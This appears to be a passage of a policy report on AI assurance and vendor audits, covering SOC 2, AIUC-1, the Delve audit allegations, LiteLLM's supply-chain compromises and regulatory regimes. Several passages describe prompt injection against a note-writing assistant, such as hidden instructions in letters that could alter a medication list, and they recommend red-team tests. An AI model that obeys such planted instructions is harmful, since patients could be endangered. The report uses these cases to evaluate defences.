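Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reported on 19 October 2026 that the AICPA and AIUC had jointly launched a certification for AI systems and agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of these systems' business risks. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of two existing forms of assurance, SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

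This pairing is sensible because the SOC 2 part can show the hospital whether the vendor protects the recordings, and the AIUC-1 part can show how the assistant responds to attacks. It goes further than the report that adds ISO/IEC 42001's controls to a SOC 2 examination, because AIUC-1 requires adversarial tests. More accounting firms are qualifying to assess companies against AIUC-1. Sensiba (2026), one of the 100 largest in the US, announced its full accreditation in November.

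Buyers may start to assume that every SOC 2 report includes AI testing, though ordinary ones don't. The combined report is most useful if the hospital gets the date and results of the latest red-team attacks along with the auditor's opinion.

In October 2026, the AICPA published a draft revision of the SOC 2 criteria, with new points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. Other new points cover managing training data, disclosing AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The AICPA also wants to merge overlapping criteria, remove unnecessary ones and add requirements where it thinks companies need to pay more attention.

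Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* confirms that points of focus aren't mandatory under the current rules. If the AICPA keeps them optional, a vendor could still get a clean report without a specific control against prompt manipulation.

The new points should still help. An auditor who reads "prompt manipulation" in the criteria is more likely to ask the vendor what happens when a letter contains hidden instructions. The vendor might then show the auditor its detector, test results and list of unfixed findings. The auditor would examine these records and probably wouldn't write a letter like that to test the system, but a vendor with no records would struggle to answer the question.

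The timetable is slow compared with AIUC's quarterly revisions. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt them early. If a vendor waits until then and its next examination covers the whole of 2028, the hospital might not see the report until early 2029. The hospital could reasonably ask the vendor to adopt the criteria sooner.

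In November, the AICPA opened a second consultation, this one on proposed updates to the criteria for how companies describe their systems in SOC 2 reports (*AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). These descriptions matter because they show readers what the auditor examined. For the note-writing assistant, a good description would name the model and its developer, the kinds of document the assistant reads and the actions it can take. The hospital could then see at once whether the vendor had left out the letter-reading feature.

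| Remedy | Who does the work | How often | Attack or document review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI | The company itself or an outside assessor | Depends on the type of assessment | Mainly document review, with attacks "where applicable" |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC tests the agent; accredited auditors examine the controls | Tests at least every three months | Both |
| SOC 2 combined with AIUC-1 | An accountant for SOC 2; AIUC and an accredited auditor for AIUC-1 | SOC 2 usually yearly; AIUC-1 tests at least every three months | Both |
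| Proposed SOC 2 criteria | An independent accountant | At each examination, usually yearly | Mainly a review of controls and records |

### Independent audits of frontier developers

The hospital would not learn from any of these schemes whether the developer of the underlying model has properly assessed the model's most serious dangers. An outsider has to examine the developer's own safety tests to determine that. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, which argues for accountants as evaluators of AI, notes that developers rarely give outsiders the access they need to check the software.

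The Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes two ways for outsiders to check a developer's assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, they examine how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support its conclusions. They may repeat some tests, review the methods or look at the whole process. In a robustness assessment, they apply their own methods.

Confirmatory assessments are closer to an ordinary audit but more demanding, because the assessor judges the developer's reasoning as well as its records. Such an assessor might have caught the gaps in Anthropic's early capability tests before the company's own review did. Robustness assessments are better for finding attacks the developer hasn't thought of, such as the jailbreaks the UK AI Security Institute has often found.

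The access an assessor needs depends on the task. To repeat a developer's test, the assessor needs the same model version, prompts and grading method. To judge the methods, the assessor needs the detailed results, including those from tests the developer ran but didn't publish. To review the whole process, the assessor also needs to talk to staff and read the arguments behind the decision to launch. To run new attacks, the assessor needs plenty of time with the model, preferably both with and without its safeguards. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic comes closest to meeting all these needs, but Anthropic's redactions showed that access to evidence doesn't guarantee permission to publish it.

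The Forum would let developers decide when outsiders assess their systems and in how much depth, based on what seems most useful. This makes sense technically, since a model for biologists and a customer service agent need different tests. But the Forum represents the developers, and a developer could choose a short review of its methods when a long series of attacks would reveal more. Anthropic's proposed federal rules on evaluators' independence would do more to prevent this.

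### Cost, track record and conflicts of interest

A vendor with thirty employees may already pay for a SOC 2 examination and two ISO audits. Adding AIUC-1 and the AI Controls Matrix would cost more money and take more engineering time, some of which could otherwise go to fixing the assistant.

Supporters can reply that the vendor can reuse much of the evidence, such as its approval record. The Cloud Security Alliance advises developers to align their assessments with ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, and KPMG already had ISO/IEC 42001 certification before it obtained AIUC-1. The adversarial tests are new work, but they are the part most worth paying for. On its website, the Alliance describes AIUC-1 as most immediately relevant to organisations already using AI agents at scale. A small vendor whose assistant only drafts notes could reasonably skip the certificate and spend the money on an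 outside red team, as long as it lets the hospital read the results.

The lack of a track record is a harder objection to answer. Zeltser, a security executive who has written about compliance reports since before SOC 2, observes that a new certification takes several cycles to settle, "as auditors compete, vendors learn, and buyers sharpen their diligence". He puts AIUC-1 at the start of that process. A comparison showing that certified agents cause fewer serious incidents than similar uncertified agents would be convincing evidence. Insurance claims could eventually supply some of the data, if insurers share it. Buyers are more familiar with SOC 2 because it is much older, but that doesn't make it a better test of an AI model.

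Conflicts of interest are the most serious objection. AIUC writes the standard, helps companies fix their gaps, tests the results and issues the certificate. A consultant who has spent weeks helping the vendor prepare may not want to conclude that the preparation failed. ISO avoids this problem by writing standards and leaving certification to others. Schellman offers only assessment, not consulting, which helps with the controls audit but doesn't make AIUC's own tests independent. Some certified companies also help shape the standard, including ElevenLabs, which is a technical contributor.

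AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If every certified assistant passes the same set of attacks, and that set omits instructions in plain view, the assistants may all fail on the same letter. The AICPA brings in accountants, who have their own professional standards but also stand to earn fees from the new service.

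The tests still have some value despite these interests. The people who know how to attack an AI agent mostly work for companies that sell the service, and a standard written without them would probably be worse. It would be better for one organisation to write the standard, another to help the vendor prepare, and a third to carry out the attacks. In the meantime, the hospital could ask a security tester who hasn't seen AIUC's tests to write a few dozen poisoned letters and try them on the certified assistant.

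## Whether a clean audit report means a secure vendor

Even if the hospital reads a SOC 2 report with a favourable opinion and no exceptions, attackers could still steal the recordings from the vendor a month later. The auditor may have checked very little, or may have checked carefully while the weakness lay elsewhere. Critics of audits tend to have the careless auditor in mind and defenders the careful one, so they often argue about different cases. Finding out whether audited companies suffer fewer breaches overall takes statistics rather than individual cases of either kind.

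### Why an auditor might go easy on a vendor

The note-writing vendor chooses and pays its auditor. It wants a favourable report soon, because the hospital won't sign without one, and an accounting firm that reports many exceptions may not get the work next year. The hospital would benefit most from a demanding audit but has no say in who does it. Auditors of financial statements have the same conflict of interest, which is why the profession has rules on independence.

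SOC 2 auditors are also under pressure from the software companies that help vendors prepare. Journal of Accountancy counted dozens of these companies in February 2026. Their tools automatically collect evidence from a vendor's systems. Most of the companies aren't accounting firms and can't sign a SOC 2 report, so some refer their customers to a network of accountants, often at small firms. An accountant who gets most clients this way has a strong reason to meet the deadline the software company advertises, which may be a few weeks or even hours. Accountants on the AICPA's SOC 2 working group warn that accepting an unrealistic deadline, or taking referrals from a company that promises its customers a good result, could call a firm's independence into question.

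An audit firm that signs many reports may have little time for each. If a firm has four people doing SOC 2 work, each working 1,800 hours a year, and it signs 1,000 reports a year, it can spend about seven hours on each. That is barely enough time to read the vendor's description of its system and talk to a few people, let alone trace 25 releases back to their approvals.

The software companies reply that they make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible, and they have a point. A tool that pulls every release record from the vendor's systems could let the auditor check all 50 releases in a year instead of a sample. The accountants who complain about fast reports are also competing with the firms that sell them. Automation becomes a problem when the software company, rather than the auditor, decides what to test and what counts as a pass.

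### The allegations against Delve

An anonymous former customer has accused one of these software companies, Delve, of doing that. Delve's founders dropped out of MIT in 2023, and the company reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The founders first worked on an AI scribe for doctors, similar to the note-writing assistant.

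The accusations against Delve appeared on 18 March 2026 (Sherry, *The Delve Scandal*). In *Delve*, the customer, writing as DeepDelver (2026), alleges that the company gave clients invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that clients could pass the risk assessment by accepting ten default risks. DeepDelver also claims that Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, and that nearly all its recent clients went to one of two audit firms, which approved the reports without real checks.

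DeepDelver describes a public "trust page" that listed security measures before the client had done any work. At the end of the process, the page allegedly still claimed a penetration test, though the client had run only an automated scan. DeepDelver says the price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, and that Delve offered to include ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if both audits had been free, $6,000 would have paid only $30 an hour for the test. DeepDelver also admits that the client knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies because it had no time to rewrite them. If this account is right, the customer also wanted a quick report.

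The most specific evidence comes from a leaked spreadsheet of client reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes a text analysis that found nearly identical wording in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, down to the same grammatical errors. All 259 type 2 reports allegedly contained identical auditor conclusions, including a sentence with a missing word. Some conclusions allegedly existed before the audit period had ended.

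Delve denies all of this. On 20 March, according to TechInformed, it said that it doesn't carry out audits or issue fake reports, that independent licensed auditors write the final opinions, and that customers may use their own auditor. It describes the allegedly invented evidence as standard templates. On 24 March, it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context. By then, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways".

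Some of the similarity may be innocent. Auditors use standard language for their opinions, and two small companies that rent the same cloud servers probably have similar controls. But standard language doesn't explain conclusions written before the end of the audit period, if that happened. The auditors' working papers would do much to settle the matter, because they should record which evidence each auditor inspected and when. Delve is right that auditors are responsible for their own opinions, but that doesn't show whether those auditors did the work.

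The dispute had reached the courts by April 2026, but only as part of a case about a data breach. A Business Insider article reposted by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle reports that several people sued Mercor, which hires gig workers to train AI, over the breach. One of the suits also names Delve and Berrie AI, a company that Delve had helped with certification, as defendants. The complaint refers to the whistleblower's account of misconduct at Delve, so it doesn't independently confirm that account, and being named in a civil suit doesn't establish that Delve did anything wrong.

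### What peer reviewers now compare

In the United States, accounting firms that do this kind of work undergo peer review, in which outside accountants examine a selection of the firm's engagements. A reviewer who reads only one SOC 2 file can easily miss copied work. A risk assessment that lists stolen passwords, lost laptops and server failures looks sensible for the note-writing vendor, but much less so once the reviewer finds the same list, in the same order, in a payroll company's file.

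The AICPA told peer reviewers in May 2026 that reviewing a single file is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Carl Mayes, the AICPA's vice president for ethics and firm quality, said some firms were "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms" instead of using professional judgement. Reviewers should now ask which platforms a firm uses, whether its timetables are reasonable and whether it adapts its work to each client.

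If the answers suggest a higher risk, the peer reviewer may select several engagements, often about five, led by different partners. The reviewer compares the reports with each other and with the previous year's, looking for identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes and tests. If the copying shows that the firm didn't follow professional standards, the reviewer will probably classify the engagements as "nonconforming". The firm is then more likely to receive a deficiency in its peer review, and it may have to change its quality management or pay an outsider to re-examine completed work. Sometimes an expert also checks the reviewer's conclusions. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact the lead reviewers of firms with SOC 2 clients early in the process.

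Peer review is well suited to catching mass-produced audits, because copying is hard to hide from a reviewer who has five files to compare. It is less likely to catch an auditor who writes an original report for each client but accepts whatever the client says. It may also come too late for the hospital, which could have relied on a bad report for a year or more before anyone reviewed the firm that signed it. Peer review covers accountants, so it doesn't help with ISO certificates, where the equivalent check is accreditation.

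A large hospital group can use the same method, since it probably has dozens of SOC 2 reports from its suppliers on file, and several may come from the same audit firm. If the report on the note-writing assistant lists the same tests and sample sizes as the report on a car park payment system, the hospital group should ask the auditor why.

### LiteLLM's certificates and its two compromises

Even an honest and careful audit may not cover the part that fails. LiteLLM, software from Berrie AI, lets a company send requests to more than 100 AI models through one connection. A vendor might use it to switch between model developers without rewriting its own product. On 31 March 2026, a public counter showed almost 3.5 million downloads in one day, according to TechInformed.

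A week earlier, attackers had published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The versions were designed to steal passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from any computer that installed them. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) reported in *Security Townhall Updates* that the first was released at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and that the packages were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them.

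LiteLLM stated on its website at the time that it was certified for SOC 2 type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled the earlier certification work. Delve says it never issues reports or certificates, so a buyer would have had to read the documents to learn which auditor had signed them.

The attack doesn't show that LiteLLM's audit was fake, though critics quickly connected the two stories. The attackers got in through Trivy, another company's security scanner, which LiteLLM ran while building its software. LiteLLM said three weaknesses had made the damage worse: it ran different jobs in a shared build environment, kept long-lived release credentials there, and hadn't locked Trivy to a specific version.

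All three weaknesses are in areas that SOC 2 covers (access, software changes and supplier management). Whether LiteLLM's auditor should have looked at them depends on how the company described its system. LiteLLM said the March attack didn't affect its cloud service or its official Docker image, a packaged version of the software. If the report described only the cloud service, the auditor could have done the job properly without examining how the company published its free package.

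An audit's scope can be very narrow. According to its title page, METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) covers only the design of one AI evaluation platform's security controls on 1 August 2025.

After the attack, LiteLLM changed its compliance supplier. *LiteLLM + Vanta* (Dholakia, 2026) announced that the company would renew both SOC 2 type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and was looking for independent auditors. On 8 September, LiteLLM published *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, which says an independent auditor validated the work but doesn't name the auditor, give the scope or period, or mention ISO/IEC 27001. In late November, LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* page still listed only SOC 2 type 2 under audits and certifications, so a buyer who needs the ISO certificate should ask whether LiteLLM has renewed it.

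Six weeks after the new report came out, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM mistakenly included a master key in a public file. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter an experimental system for running AI agents. The system held a login token for the account that owned all of LiteLLM's code on GitHub.

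The attacker used that token to run programs inside LiteLLM's repositories and steal more credentials, including two engineers' tokens. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026), a report from the security firm Socket, also describes signs of this activity 11 days before the malicious release.

LiteLLM's release gate normally required one engineer to start a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, to approve it. That week, the company had let a second engineer approve releases instead, so that it could publish fixes faster. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it. The malicious version went out at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October and stayed on PyPI for roughly an hour and 40 minutes. The Docker images stayed up for almost an hour longer, while LiteLLM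 woke the people who could remove them.

| What went wrong | When | Whether the September report could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM didn't cancel the exposed master key | From 27 May | Yes, if the audit covered those weeks and the auditor examined this incident |
| An experimental system held a token with the owner's full powers | By 10 October | Only if the system was in scope and already held the token during the audit period |
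| LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule | In the week of the attack | No, because the report was already out |

The approval record is the most worrying part for anyone who relies on sampling. If an auditor later sampled this release, the record would show that one engineer had started it and another had approved it, as the relaxed rule required, so the control would appear to have worked. The older rule was better because an attacker with only a stolen token couldn't press a button on a device in the office. Even so, Jensen and Wang point out that an attacker with the owner's powers could have switched that rule off. The note-writing vendor should therefore make sure that nobody who can publish a release can change the approval rule alone, and that any change to the rule alerts several people at once.

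LiteLLM's move from Delve to Vanta is unusually informative because attackers compromised its releases both while it was relying on the disputed certification and after an audit with a different supplier. One company's history isn't enough to determine which audit was better, but the October attack is a reason not to assume that a more reputable auditor would have solved the problem. LiteLLM has acknowledged that its security improvements after March did not prevent the October attack. Customers on its private enterprise release were unaffected, and a vendor that installs new versions only after its own checks would probably have escaped too.

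### What an auditor promises

Defenders of SOC 2 can accept nearly all of this without giving up their position. Jeff Brown, a security adviser quoted by IANS, says that a type 2 report "was never meant to be a security guarantee". It gives reasonable assurance that particular controls worked during a particular period. Similarly, a favourable audit of a company's accounts doesn't guarantee that the company will stay in business, and the audit isn't worthless if a competitor later ruins the company. On this view, a buyer who took LiteLLM's report as a guarantee against attacks had misread it.

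This reply is sound for a careful audit of a clearly stated scope, but not if the auditor never tested the controls. The allegations against Delve are therefore more damaging to SOC 2 than either attack on LiteLLM because, if the allegations are true, customers didn't get even the limited assurance they had paid for.

Vendors also encourage the misreading. LiteLLM's chief executive presented recertification as part of a commitment to being "the most secure and transparent AI Gateway possible". A hospital manager who reads this beside a SOC 2 logo will take the logo as evidence of security in general. Defenders of audits would be more persuasive if they objected to such advertising as strongly as they object to critics who expect too much of audits.

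The hospital can still check whether the limited promise is being kept. IANS recommends asking whether the auditor designed its own tests, how many clients it audits a year and whether it has a business relationship with the compliance software company. If the vendor publishes a trust page, IANS suggests picking five to 10 controls at random and looking for current evidence behind each one. The hospital could ask the vendor to show this evidence during a video call. For example, if the vendor claims to test its backups, an engineer should be able to show the date and result of the latest test within a few minutes.

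### Whether audited companies have fewer breaches

An audit can't rule out breaches, but it could still be worth having if it makes them rarer. Comparing breach rates at certified and uncertified companies may not show whether it does, because certified companies chose to be audited and may already have been more careful.

Suppose careful vendors have a 2% chance of a breach each year, careless ones have a 6% chance, and audits don't affect either figure. If 80% of audited vendors are careful, their average breach rate is 2.8%. If only 40% of unaudited vendors are careful, their average is 4.4%. The audited vendors' breach rate would then be 36% lower, even though the audits prevented no breaches.

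Selection can also work the other way, with certification attracting less trustworthy companies. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2006) compared websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, with sites that didn't. Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. By that measure, about 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Edelman argued that TRUSTe did little to verify applicants, so its seal appealed most to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways.

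A SOC 2 examination is far more demanding than those seals were, and sending spam is a different problem from being breached. The hospital therefore can't use Edelman's figures to estimate how often SOC 2 vendors are breached, but the figures do show what can happen when a certificate is easy to get. If a careless vendor can buy a clean report in a few weeks with almost no work, it has more reason to do so than a careful vendor with a good reputation, and the report may stop being useful to buyers.

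Insurance data look more encouraging. Cyber Essentials is a UK government certification scheme for basic security measures such as firewalls and prompt software updates. The government promotes it by saying that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. The measures plausibly account for some of the difference, since they block many common attacks. But organisations that adopt them may also be smaller, have less data worth stealing or employ better technicians, and the comparison alone can't separate these causes. The result also may not apply to SOC 2, because Cyber Essentials prescribes specific technical measures, whereas a SOC 2 auditor mostly tests controls that the vendor has chosen.

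Selection is a bigger problem for a regulator than for the hospital. A regulator deciding whether to make audits compulsory needs to know whether an audit prevents breaches. The hospital is choosing among existing vendors, so a certificate that merely identifies the careful ones would still help it. In the made-up example, picking an audited vendor lowers the hospital's risk from 4.4% to 2.8% even though the audit does nothing to prevent breaches. This advantage shrinks once every hospital demands a report, because careless vendors then have to get one too.

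A better study would follow the same companies before and after their first audit and compare them with similar companies that certified later. It would also have to account for changes in detection, because a company that starts keeping proper logs for its auditor may discover break-ins it would previously have missed. Its recorded breaches could then rise even as its security improves. Insurers are well placed to do this because they know which clients are certified, how large those clients are and what they claim for. For the results to be useful to the hospital, insurers would also need to record who signed each report and whether the system that failed was within the audit's scope.

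## What regulated buyers and regulators accept as evidence

How much a SOC 2 report counts as evidence depends on who is buying and what the product will do. Most of the rules below leave the buyer responsible for the decision, and few mention attacks on a language model.

| Setting | Does SOC 2 or an ISO certificate satisfy the rule? | Is attack testing compulsory? | Who can refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
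| US patient data | No, though either can inform the hospital's own evaluation | No named test | The hospital |
| US medical devices | No | Regulators expect security testing of connected devices | The FDA |
| Utah's AI prescribing pilot | No, the state sets terms in a contract | Whatever testing the contract contains | Two state offices |
| US banks | No, though a bank may weigh them | Not for generative AI | The bank |
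| EU financial firms | Not alone, for important functions | Yearly security tests, plus live attacks at selected firms | The firm, and its supervisor as a last resort |
| US federal agencies | SOC 2 opens the entry level only | Security assessment, with no set red-team test of the model | The certifying programme, then each agency |
| High-risk AI in the EU | No | The system must resist attack | The developer or an outside body, depending on the product |

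### Patient data and HIPAA

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to both the hospital and the note-writing vendor, because the vendor handles patient data on the hospital's behalf. The two must sign a business associate agreement, in which the vendor promises to protect the data and report breaches. The vendor needs a similar agreement with the developer whose model processes the transcripts.

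No certificate establishes that a hospital complies with HIPAA's Security Rule. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains in *Are we required to “certify” our organization’s compliance* that the hospital must instead periodically evaluate how well its policies and procedures meet the rule, either itself or by hiring an outside firm. HHS doesn't recognise private certifications, and buying one doesn't relieve the hospital of its duties.

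Much of the risk in a hospital lies in practices that a vendor's certifier never examines. Doctors on one ward may share a login, or the hospital may keep old recordings that it no longer needs. A vendor's "HIPAA certified" label is a private company's opinion. The hospital can still use the vendor's SOC 2 report in its own evaluation, as evidence about the part of the system that the vendor runs.

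Under a 2021 amendment, HHS must consider whether an organisation has followed recognised security practices, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework, for the previous 12 months. Following them can reduce a fine or shorten an investigation, but the organisation has to show that it actually did so.

The evaluation standard doesn't name red teaming or penetration testing. HHS proposed an annual penetration test in January 2025, which would help protect the recordings but wouldn't reveal that a hidden paragraph can remove warfarin from a note. HHS investigates complaints and breaches but doesn't approve purchases in advance, so only the hospital can reject the assistant on privacy grounds.

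### What the FDA asks before sale

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep software off the market only if it is a medical device, which depends largely on its intended use. An assistant that only transcribes and summarises consultations will usually fall outside the definition. Software that advises doctors can also fall outside it, provided it doesn't analyse medical images and the doctor can check the basis for each recommendation. A vendor that adds a feature to read heart traces and suggest a diagnosis will probably need the FDA's permission to sell it.

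Most devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of devices with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. For AI devices, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that companies describe the model and its data, and report the model's performance on data kept separate from training. The agency also wants to know whether performance differs between groups of patients.

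By law, a company whose medical device runs software and can connect to the internet must also submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities after launch and a list of the device's software components. FDA guidance recommends that the company do penetration testing and submit the results. The testing is meant to cover both conventional security flaws and attacks specific to the product, so a company whose device reads outside documents would struggle to justify leaving out prompt injection.

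None of the three audits replaces this evidence. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for medical device makers, but even a certificate for that standard doesn't exempt a company from FDA inspection. For models that change, the FDA sensibly lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, how the company will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

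### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a trial that resembles the release gates in earlier sections more closely than anything in HIPAA does. The start-up Nolla Health charges patients $4.99 for an app that analyses photos of their faces and prescribes creams for mild to moderate acne. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that patients with severe or complicated acne go to a human doctor.

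Physician oversight loosens in three stages. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues the prescription and a physician reviews it afterwards. Physicians then check only a weekly sample. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, instead says the second stage covers approximately the next 500 patients, which would end it near the 600th.

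The order of the stages is sound because a mistake in the first stage reaches a physician before it reaches a pharmacy. But the numbers are small. If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Fadul told KSL that Nolla had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which is better evidence about rare errors if those cases resemble the patients who now use the app.

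The last stage detects problems slowly. Suppose physicians check 20 cases a week and the AI makes a serious error in 1% of them. The physicians would have an 82% chance of finding no serious errors in a given week, and would need about 15 weeks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Random sampling is also a poor way to catch deliberate misuse, such as someone uploading another person's photos to obtain a prescription. A stricter design would tie each stage to an error rate as well as a number of patients, so that the pilot couldn't move on if the AI made too many errors with the first hundred patients.

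The state's contract with Nolla has several features that developers' voluntary policies lack. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow the safety protocol in its proposal throughout the 12-month pilot. Any change to the proposal needs the written agreement of every party, so Nolla can't loosen its limits on its own. Its terms of service can't disclaim liability for physical harm caused by the AI's outputs. The agreement also requires basic security measures, such as keeping test systems separate from live ones, and allows Nolla to share data with auditors vetted by the state.

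Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a pilot needs approval from both the office and the head of the agency that regulates the industry. Doctors have less power over pilots. Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter in which 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board raised concerns about an earlier pilot, in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The head of the AI office told KSL that board members had taken part in planning the acne pilot.

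Nolla sends the state monthly reports on the number of patients and any outcomes it has observed. It can't advertise the agreement as an endorsement. The agreement leaves federal law in place, so Utah's permission doesn't settle whether software that assesses acne from photographs needs FDA clearance.

### Banks and their suppliers in the United States

A bank might buy a version of the assistant to summarise customer calls. Until April 2026, its staff would probably have turned first to the 2011 guidance on model risk, in which American regulators told banks to have someone independent of the developers test and challenge their models. The regulators have now replaced that guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents they withdrew with it, including a booklet for bank examiners.

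OCC's new *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, doesn't cover the bank's assistant because it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which fits a credit score much better than a summary of a phone call. For the models it does cover, the guidance discusses testing, validation and products from outside suppliers but sets no enforceable standard, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They consider it most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

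Banks are buying these products now, although regulators have a reasonable case for waiting, because rules written for credit models might fit chatbots badly. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the risks of agentic AI themselves. It cites a report that lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave large gaps. The regulators said in April that they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

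The agencies' 2023 guidance on outside suppliers is more useful here. It covers the relationship from planning and choosing a supplier to monitoring it and ending the contract. A bank may consider SOC reports and certifications against international standards, and the guidance suggests checking whether their scope and results are relevant to the service. The bank remains responsible. It can ask the supplier for red-team results, and should if the assistant can change an account, but the guidance doesn't specify a test or a passing score. The bank's own risk staff can refuse the product, and regulators can object later if the bank managed the supplier unsafely.

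### DORA and attacks on live systems

European financial firms have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and many others, along with the technology services they buy.

DORA lets firms contract only with technology suppliers that meet appropriate information security standards. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is an obvious way to show this, but the firm remains fully responsible for complying with the law. If the service supports a critical or important function, such as payments, the contract must give the firm and its regulators rights to inspect and audit the supplier. Under the detailed rules, the firm may use certificates and other auditors' reports if it checks their scope and quality, but it can't rely on them alone over time.

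Firms other than the very smallest must also test the systems that support those functions at least once a year. DORA lists penetration testing among the possible methods. Supervisors select some larger firms that must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, a much harder exercise, at least every three years. Testers study the attackers likely to target the firm, then imitate them against its live systems for at least 12 weeks. The firm may sometimes use its own testers but must use outside testers for every third test. Suppliers whose services are in scope must cooperate.

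A test like this is closer to a red-team campaign than to an audit, but it doesn't automatically include the AI. If the bank's assistant reads customers' emails and can start a refund, a good team would try hiding instructions in an email. The team may reasonably ignore an assistant that only summarises calls for a training department.

Supervisors also oversee the suppliers on which much of the industry depends, and named the first 19 in November 2025. If one of these suppliers leaves a serious risk unaddressed, a national supervisor can, as a last resort, order firms to suspend their use of its service. The list may include the cloud company that hosts the thirty-employee vendor's product, though it won't include the vendor itself.

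### FedRAMP and government purchasing

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for assessing the security of cloud services. It assesses a service once, and many agencies can then reuse the evidence. It called a successful result an authorisation until May 2026 and now calls it a certification. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), from a preview of the current rules, still requires each agency to authorise a service itself before using it in a federal system.

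The main route for AI products is FedRAMP 20x, a faster process that replaces long written descriptions of security with measurable indicators. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was no longer a pilot, and set 11 June 2027 as the last day for new applications under Rev5, the older process. FedRAMP (2026) explained the new classes in July.

| Class | Older equivalent | AI products by early November 2026 |
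|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready, a preliminary status | Open to new products since August |
| B | Low | Gemini for Government, through the pilot |
| C | Moderate | Perplexity, under the full rules; ChatGPT, through the pilot |
| D | High | None |

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was the first company to get a Class C certification under the full FedRAMP 20x rules, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026). Nearly 100 other products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic.

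In FedRAMP certification, SOC 2 is useful only at the entry level, Class A. FedRAMP (2026) accepts a type 2 SOC 2 report from the past 12 months as a basis for Class A, but ISO/IEC 27001 isn't on the list of accepted frameworks. The company must also submit proof of the audit engagement and explain how it meets a set of FedRAMP's own rules, and FedRAMP warns that "just saying 'see SOC 2 report' is not particularly helpful".

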